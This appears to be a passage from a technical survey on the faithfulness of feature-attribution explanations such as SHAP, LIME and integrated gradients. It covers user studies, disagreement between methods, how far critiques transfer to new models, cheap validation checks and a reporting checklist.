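Readers can draw a false conclusion from an explanation that matches the model exactly. In the earlier linear credit model, the applicant's €12,000 of debt has an attribution of −0.24, compared with owing nothing. That number is correct, but a loan officer might conclude that paying off the debt would raise her score by 0.24. This mistakes an attribution for a causal effect, because paying off the debt can change other columns too. If she uses her savings, and the model adds 0.00001 to the score per euro of savings, the lost savings lower her score by 0.12, so it rises by only 0.12 overall.

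A bank analyst who reads one of these explanations might conclude that people with more debt are less likely to repay. This mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about the world. The model may have learned a pattern that holds only among past customers, or it may use debt as a stand-in for something else.

The third misreading is to assume that an attribution map is faithful because it looks convincing. For example, a person sees that the map highlights the dog and concludes that the network recognised the dog. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias. The network may use different features than a person would, and the person then accepts a wrong map because it looks right.

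Researchers make the same mistake when they score explanations against human annotations. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists this practice as a trap. One of its examples is a restaurant review with the phrase "used to be my favorite". A reader expects "used to be" to count against the restaurant, but if the model simply reacts to "favorite", a faithful explanation will highlight that word and look wrong to the reader.

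### SHAP and LIME as evidence about data

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often business researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. Among more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, it found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data, typically that a feature had a positive or negative effect, that it mattered more than another, or that it was among the most important. One paper used SHAP to identify what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan services accordingly.

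The 42% of papers that made this kind of inference did not necessarily reach false conclusions. To test how reliable the inference is, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data from linear formulas, trained models on it and explained their predictions. They then compared the explanations with the true marginal effects, meaning how much the outcome changes with one feature when the others stay fixed. The explanations typically got even the signs of these effects wrong too often to be reliable, and they got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

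Much of the mismatch for SHAP follows from its definition. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the feature's average. Suppose the weight on income is 0.00001 per euro and the average income is €25,000. An applicant who earns €20,000 gets −0.05 and one who earns €30,000 gets +0.05, although the same increase in income would help both equally. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, half the applicants get a negative value for a feature with a positive effect.

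Ragodos and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each SHAP value by that difference. For the first applicant, dividing −0.05 by −€5,000 recovers the weight of 0.00001. The division fails for someone with exactly average income and magnifies small errors for anyone close to the average. For LIME, increasing some settings improved the match. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP and LIME for a single model did not help. The LIME results come from a version without bins, so they don't measure how well the library's default performs.

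None of these remedies fully solved the problem. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers can use explanations to propose hypotheses about data but need other analyses to test them. Even a perfect estimate of a marginal effect describes only an association, so the hotel manager could not learn from it what to change.

### Experiments with users

Machine-learning researchers seldom test explanations on people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three major conferences. It classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. These figures are rough, because in a check of 25 answers, its answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time. That error rate is about as large as the 11%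 figure itself.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use such tools. Krishna, Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that data scientists often struggle to understand and use explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite it for a more worrying finding, that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations even when they misunderstand and misuse them. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has helped.

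Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, measured users' performance instead. They showed 320 lay users photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Each user judged 30 photographs, either of everyday categories in ImageNet or of 120 dog breeds. One group saw only the label and confidence with each photograph, and each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation.

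Two of the groups saw heatmaps that explain the network. One group's heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and the other's with extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. Another group saw heatmaps from a salient-object detector, which marks the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's embedding. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

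| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users of nearest neighbours did significantly better than users of Grad-CAM and of the object detector. Their lead over Grad-CAM users was 3.5 points, about half the standard deviation between users. On dog breeds, users of nearest neighbours and of extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those with no explanation, by 4.5 and 5 points respectively.

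The choice of images matters for these results. Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones, and ones they had subtly altered to make the network fail. The label was wrong for two thirds of the images, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. They also found that explanations other than the object detector's heatmaps tended to make users accept labels more often, which greatly lowers scores when so many labels are wrong.

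The ranking on dogs changed when the altered images were left out and the rest were weighted by how often each type occurs in practice. Users shown nearest neighbours scored 82.9%. The network alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence was high enough, scored 81.1%, and all the other groups scored lower than that. On ImageNet, the network alone scored 80.8%, users who saw only its confidence scored 84.8%, and users with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%.

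Heatmaps helped people on ordinary photographs of familiar things. But the object detector's heatmaps, which contain no information about the classifier, also brought a gain of at least about 6 points over the network alone. A heatmap can apparently help by drawing people's attention to the object, whether or not it is faithful to the classifier.

The nearest neighbours always came from the predicted class, so they also helped by showing users what that class looks like, which has little to do with explaining the network. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. That difference is enough to reject the label, but it doesn't show why the network chose it. For dogs, the neighbours often looked nearly identical to the photograph even when the predicted breed was wrong, and lay users couldn't tell the two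 apart.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours scored 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. Lay users also scored higher with nearest neighbours, but with so few researchers the size of the gap is very uncertain. The experiments left out the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP because their maps were too noisy to be useful in a pilot study.

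Three common benchmarks for heatmaps measure how well the highlighted area matches a box that a person drew around the object. A close match makes a heatmap plausible, but these scores hardly predicted whether users made the right decision. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

Results outside image classification are more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which attributions helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews, predict the category of a book and predict a patient's risk of low blood oxygen. Highlighted words also helped people answer quiz questions. On house prices, attributions were marginally useful and sometimes harmful.

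Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them understand the model better. In one of the language studies, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved results because they made people more likely to accept the system's answer, right or wrong. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The user accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates to 90%, the total rises to 82, although the user now catches only 1 of the 10 errors. Reporting accuracy separately for the system's right and wrong answers would show this.

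### When methods disagree

People who use several methods often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from three companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To compare explanations, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. All but one thought the feature scores couldn't be compared between methods.

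Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method ranks debt first with a negative sign, then income (positive) and age (negative). Another ranks debt first with a positive sign, then age (negative) and income (positive). The measures give these results:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 1 |
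| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure of agreement, so there is no single rate at which methods disagree.

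One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news texts and one contained photographs. One of the tabular datasets, COMPAS, describes defendants using only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, the feature rankings from 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher, but it was calculated on the top five of the seven features, and two random lists of that length would already share 71% on average.

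On news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, since Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to stabilise.

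On the COMPAS data, the four gradient methods fell into two pairs. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. This split appeared even for logistic regression, a simple model with one fixed weight per feature. The other tabular dataset, on loan applicants, generally showed the same split. On news texts, the rankings from all four methods correlated highly, though those from integrated gradients did so less than the rest.

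Gradient and gradient × input can rank the same features differently, as a linear credit model shows. Its weights are 0.00001 per euro of income and −0.00002 per euro of debt, and the applicant has an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000. The gradient ranks debt first because its weight is larger in magnitude. Gradient × input gives 0.30 for income and −0.24 for debt, so it ranks income first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of one more euro, while gradient × input measures the contribution of the whole amount.

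Sarpong and Commey make this reply in general terms. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties the user prefers. The reply is convincing for the gradient methods on logistic regression, which could agree only if at least one of them gave a wrong answer. It doesn't justify disagreement between two runs of LIME, because both runs estimate the same quantity.

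Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may also disagree because simple explanations may fit models worse as the models become more complex, and each method may then be wrong in its own way. In their tabular experiments, the methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the methods could also have disagreed because they answer different questions.

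*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that its explanations agree more with each other. This may reduce users' confusion, but the explanations then describe a different model.

### How practitioners choose and check

Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, about half from academia and half from industry, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to see how people choose between conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and gradient × input 7.0% of the times it was.

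Participants' reasons for preferring one explanation over another rarely involved checking the model. In 33% of cases, they considered one method inherently better because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they preferred LIME or SHAP for tabular data. One participant noticed that gradient × input highlighted only age and race and took this as a possible sign of bias in the underlying data, using an explanation of the model to infer something about the world.

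The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of participants resolved disagreements with ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 people who reported meeting such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear method. The other two proposed measuring fidelity, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that the many available metrics leave users unsure how to proceed.

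Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar habits in a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 70.6%. Respondents mostly chose methods because they were easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind them.

Asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 35.3% had used a quantitative measure, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Most of this last group assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can reveal a surprising result, but it tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

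In the survey, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem, but 76.5% said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Both can be true, since someone can find a real error in a dataset with a method they can't validate. However, respondents were giving their opinion of the benefit, which the survey did not measure.

Even for a random sample of 34 respondents, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 40% for the 23.5% who did not test faithfulness, and from about 29% to 61% for the 44.1% who did not know how to check quality. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Of the respondents, 24 worked in academia and only 6 in industry, so the percentages are weak evidence of how banks or hospitals check their explanations.

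## When citing a published critique is enough

A developer who hasn't tested an explanation can cite a published test of the method on another model. Whether that is enough depends on what the test showed and what the developer wants to claim.

### What each kind of critique establishes

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. Sarpong and Commey point out that completeness is a property of integrated gradients itself, not a hypothesis about a dataset or network. An author can therefore apply a theorem to a new model without an experiment, but has to check that the theorem's assumptions hold. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg's first proof that a kernel width can make a linear model's coefficient vanish doesn't cover the LIME library's default settings, because it assumes distances between the original values.

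*The Attribution Impossibility* gives its main condition, collinearity, in its subtitle. Features are collinear when one is nearly an exact linear function of others, as in a form that records income twice but not in one with unrelated columns. The paper's proofs start from 14 axioms and are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe the bank's models.

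Authors should take a theorem's conditions from the original paper, because surveys often shorten them. For example, an author who relied on Sarpong and Commey's summary of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem might cite the theorem against the plain gradient, which it doesn't cover.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a failure can happen, and later successes don't change that. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

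A measured rate applies to the model, data and settings that produced it. Zhou and colleagues found very different agreement rates for tumours and sepsis. An author can cite these rates to show how much LIME's stability varies, but can't use either to predict the rate for a credit model.

A user study's results apply to the users and task it tested. Nguyen and colleagues' results with nearest neighbours differed even between everyday photographs and dog breeds. Their findings are a good reason to test nearest neighbours with loan officers, but they are not evidence that seeing neighbours would improve loan officers' decisions.

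### Four claims about LIME

A citation is enough to support the claim that LIME can be unstable. Zhou and colleagues' tumour case proves it, so repeating the demonstration on another public dataset would add nothing.

"LIME is unstable" is a different claim, and it is sometimes false. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, ran LIME repeatedly on three kinds of classifier and four datasets of network traffic. In 6 of the 12 combinations, all runs returned the same top features. Those six covered all three classifiers on the same two datasets, which suggests that LIME's stability depended heavily on the data.

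Agreement between runs also depended on how LIME built the neighbourhood. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with their own version, which draws samples that follow network protocol rules. For example, it sets TCP-only flags to zero for all other traffic. In the six combinations where standard LIME's runs agreed perfectly, the Jaccard index between runs of the new version ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. The new version changes both the sampling and the repair of invalid records, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the agreement. It also doesn't show that standard LIME's repeatable explanations were wrong.

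An author who rejects LIME because of a published critique needs to cite it and check that its settings match the ones they would have used. For example, Tan and colleagues found that LIME gave image samples tiny weights when it used Euclidean distance. That finding doesn't justify rejecting LIME if the developer would have used the library's default cosine distance.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn that an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees. They recommend stating whether each claim about a method concerns the algorithm, the code or both, and keeping numbered versions of the description as the method changes. They give a fact sheet for LIME as an example. A critic of LIME can follow this advice by naming the library version, distance metric, kernel width and number of samples.

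Some reasons for avoiding LIME don't require a critique. If the bank's model takes 0.2 seconds per query, an explanation with 5,000 samples takes about 17 minutes when the queries run one after another. That may be too slow for a branch office, however good the explanation is. The author can use this to justify choosing another method, but not to claim that LIME would have given a wrong explanation.

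The claim that LIME's explanation of a author's own model is unreliable usually needs support from an experiment on that model. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 combinations show that the same library, used on similar data, could give either perfect agreement or less than perfect agreement. The author also has to say what "unreliable" means. Repeated runs can show that an explanation is unstable, but showing that it is unfaithful requires changing inputs and observing how the model responds.

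The size of an experiment limits what a developer can claim from it. If they run LIME 20 times for each of 30 randomly chosen applicants and the top feature changes between runs for none of them, it might still change for up to about 10% of all applicants (at 95% confidence). If it changes for 12 of the 30, the developer can say the problem is common for this model.

An experiment is unnecessary when the conclusion follows from the algorithm and a known fact about the model. For example, the gradient of a random forest is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot rank the features. Likewise, default LIME groups incomes into bins, so a developer who knows that the credit model treats two incomes from the same bin differently can conclude that the explanation is too coarse without running LIME.

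The claim "our method is better than LIME" always needs a direct comparison. A critique of LIME doesn't show that an alternative does better, because the alternative may have the same fault or a different one. This claim matters because many papers introduce new methods, including 77% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed.

Which explanation method scores best can depend on the measure. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared five ways of scoring words, including LIME, KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with log-odds. In one comparison, S1-SHAP had the best deletion score, 0.180 compared with 0.194 for LIME. This score averages the model's output as the highest-ranked words are removed, so lower is better. But LIME had the best comprehensiveness score, 2.772 compared with 2.681 for S1-SHAP. This score measures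 how far the output falls, in log-odds, without the highest-ranked words, so higher is better.

Across four models, S1-SHAP did significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP when measured by changes in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but the two methods did not differ significantly when measured by changes in probability (p = 0.606). An author who reported only the log-odds result would be testing the new method only on the scale it was designed for.

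A fair comparison gives LIME the same number of queries and the same effort in choosing its settings as the new method. The author should choose the measures before seeing the results and report any results where LIME wins. The claim then covers the models and measures tested.

### How far results transfer

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a faithfulness result carries over to another model or task. They tested the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight text datasets and two networks, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) and RoBERTa (a transformer). For the LSTM, they also tested attention weights.

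The Recursive ROAR test modifies the remove-and-retrain procedure (ROAR). It masks the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network, and computes new explanations before masking the next 10%. Recomputing the explanations accounts for redundant tokens. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. A faithful explanation of the retrained network should now rank "liked" highly, so the test masks it next. On artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative and redundant, Recursive ROAR matched the correct result and ordinary ROAR did not.

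Madsen and colleagues summarise each result in one score. Suppose that at every masking level, accuracy is 80% after masking random tokens, 60% after masking the highest-ranked ones and 40% after masking the whole text. Masking the highest-ranked tokens lowers accuracy by 20 points more than random masking does, out of a possible 40, so the explanation scores 50%. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

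| Dataset | Network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic stories) | LSTM | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic stories) | RoBERTa | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

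On SNLI, integrated gradients was the worst of the three methods for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. An author who cited the LSTM result against integrated gradients would have been wrong about RoBERTa on the same data. The task also matters. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored highest on IMDB and lowest on all three bAbI tasks. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't make a general recommendation and that practitioners have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

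The differences between the networks are less consistent than the SNLI rows suggest. On three of the eight datasets (SNLI, IMDB and SST, a set of short film reviews), two of the gradient methods ranked in opposite orders on the two networks, and their 95% intervals didn't overlap on either one. On the other five, the rankings were similar or too uncertain to compare. The networks also differed in accuracy (on SNLI, the LSTM scored 78% and RoBERTa 91%), so some of the difference in faithfulness may come from accuracy rather than design.

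The score of −27.9 is especially uncertain, with an interval from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues also describe a fault in the test, which was most visible in this case. The explanations are for the correct label, so the choice of masked words can reveal that label. If the procedure masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and a retrained network can learn this. This leak makes an explanation look less faithful than it is.

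Newer experiments support the main conclusion, although none repeats the original experiment exactly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on groups of models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, the faithfulness violation rate was 6% for both methods. On wine quality, it was 20% for LIME and 26% for SHAP.

The paper also reports a rank correlation as a measure of faithfulness, which is about 0 for random attributions. For SHAP, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models of house prices but averaged 0.29 on the wine data. Changing the dataset changed the correlation far more here than replacing one good model with another. This is some support for relying on an earlier test after retraining a similar model on the same data.

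One method's lead over another may also not transfer from one dataset to another. In a test of whether attributions respond proportionally, LIME failed in 33% of cases and SHAP in 51% on the housing data, but on the wine data they failed in 69% and 70%.

Language models show similar variation. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, the gradient of Llama 3.1 beat random words 97.2% of the time on inference and 42.2% on news topics. On German sentiment, GPT-2's attention weights beat random words 52.4% of the time for texts written in German and 34.1% for English reviews translated into German. A result may therefore not hold for a different collection of texts, even with the same model, method and language.

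### The case for repeating and the case for citing

An author who only wants to say that attributions can be unfaithful has no reason to repeat a well-known demonstration, which takes time and computation that could go into testing something new. Recursive ROAR, for example, trains 45 networks for each explanation method, dataset and model, using nine masking levels from 10% to 90% and five random seeds. Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

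Citing an old critique as if it had settled the question is also risky. Several earlier papers judged attention weights unfaithful, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradients. Madsen and colleagues object that the gradient may itself be unfaithful, so the correlation is weak evidence either way. They used the same LSTM design and datasets as much of that literature and found attention among the most faithful measures on every dataset except SST.

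A critique can also stop applying when developers change how they train the model. A common objection to removal tests is that the network has never seen texts with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) greatly weakens this objection by fine-tuning the model on partly masked texts. It then masks the highest-ranked tokens step by step without retraining, and checks at each step that the masked text still resembles the model's training data.

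However, the results of such a test apply to the fine-tuned model. Basu and Chakraborty make this point about F-Fidelity, which also relies on fine-tuning. It shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, but an auditor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model in use. They also say that F-Fidelity takes hours of fine-tuning per configuration, while their own comparison with random words takes minutes.

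When the method or model is new, running a published test on it is better than citing the test's earlier results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier called HiT, cites Adebayo and colleagues' warning that convincing maps can mislead, then runs the weight randomization test on HiT's own maps. The maps changed substantially when the weights were random. Earlier results could not have shown this about HiT because they covered other networks and methods.

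Official guidance can go out of date too. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued Circular 2022-03 on the notices lenders must send after credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, so a bank can't cite it as current guidance on checking explanations.

### Six cheap checks

A developer can often run a small test in less time than it takes to establish whether an old result applies. None of these checks requires training a new model:

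| Check | What to compare | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated LIME runs | Top features and signs over 20 seeds | 19 more explanations |
| Two kernel widths | Signs and ranking at both widths | A second regression on the same samples |
| Two embedding layers | The nearest examples and their labels | One pass over the training data can store both layers |
| Two reference inputs | Signs and ranking for each reference | A second set of gradients, often 20 to 300 per input |
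| Randomized weights | The explanation before and after | One explanation per random network |
| Random feature sets | The effect of the highlighted features and of 50 random sets of equal size | About 50 queries per input |

On tabular data, El-Mahmoud and colleagues' version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation. At that rate, 20 runs would take about 34 seconds for one input and just under an hour for 100. Their version of integrated gradients took 0.055 seconds, so a second reference adds almost no time. The second kernel width needs no new queries in standard LIME, because the width changes only the weights of samples the model has already scored.

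Each check tests a different claim. If debt ranks first in only 12 of 20 LIME runs, the developer shouldn't report a firm ranking. If a feature's sign changes with the kernel width or reference input, the developer has to say which neighbourhood or comparison the explanation describes, though the change isn't necessarily an error. If the nearest neighbour at a different layer has the opposite label, the single example is poor evidence for the prediction.

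When a developer compares explanations of many inputs with random sets, about four of every 100 explanations that are no better than random would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so Basu and Chakraborty correct for multiple tests. The comparison works poorly for a table with only a few columns, as it does for very short texts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing one block of the network, or using a partly trained version, as alternatives to randomizing all the weights. If an explanation looks the same halfway through training as at the end, it can't account for what the model learned in between. Tree models have no layers of weights, so a developer would have to retrain on shuffled labels instead, which is usually quick for trees.

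Passing all six checks doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. A method can be stable, sensitive to the weights and better than random features, and still rank two important features in the wrong order. A check can also be too easy to pass on a particular task, as the dispute over the randomization tests showed.

Sarpong and Commey propose a few checks for developers to make before treating a disagreement between two methods as a real conflict. The developer first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their reference inputs and how each handles absent features. Next, the developer reruns each method with more compute to see how much of the difference is approximation error. The disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains when all of these match.

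### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey's survey, published in July 2026, ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Items 1 to 3 specify the question, items 4 to 7 the method and items 8 to 10 the evidence. The last column shows what a bank might report for the invented loan applicant:

| Item | What to report | Example for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training and explained output | Credit model, probability of repayment, 0.42 |
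| 2 | Features, grouping and display | Four columns in quartiles, signed coefficients |
| 3 | Reference input or distribution | The bank's training data |
| 4 | Meaning of an absent feature, or how samples arise | Each column drawn independently |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | 5,000 samples, kernel width of 1 |
| 6 | Mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Coefficients need not add up to the score |
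| 7 | Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | Debt ranked first in 15 of 20 runs |
| 8 | Result of a randomization test | Ranking changed after training on shuffled labels |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Changing debt moved the score most; top-feature agreement of 0.61 |
| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Income and job tenure interact |

The checklist would have prevented several misunderstandings in this literature. Readers would learn from item 3 that two maps of the same digit compare it with different images, and from item 5 whether a critique of a certain kernel width applies. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

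Their own two examples show that filling it in doesn't guarantee a complete report. In the first, SHAP explains a credit-risk model made of decision trees. The entry for item 9 gives a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, although the item requires both. The entry for item 7 reports no sampling error because the computation is exact. But it is exact only for the 1,000 reference records used, and a different draw of 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions.

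In the second example, integrated gradients explains an image classifier and passes the randomization test, but the entry omits how the test measured similarity. Adebayo and colleagues' result for this method depended on whether the measure included the signs of the attributions, so "pass" could describe either a map that changed completely or one that kept its outline.

The checklist is also limited to methods that give each feature a score. For nearest neighbours, the developer would have to report the layer, the distance measure, the number of neighbours and whether the labels are recorded outcomes or model predictions. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets do include explanations by example. They also cover who the explanation is for, what it might reveal about the training data and whether anyone has tested it with users.

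Even a careful report depends on the honesty of whoever supplies the model. Developers can build models whose local explanations look harmless, so an explanation alone cannot serve as audit evidence.
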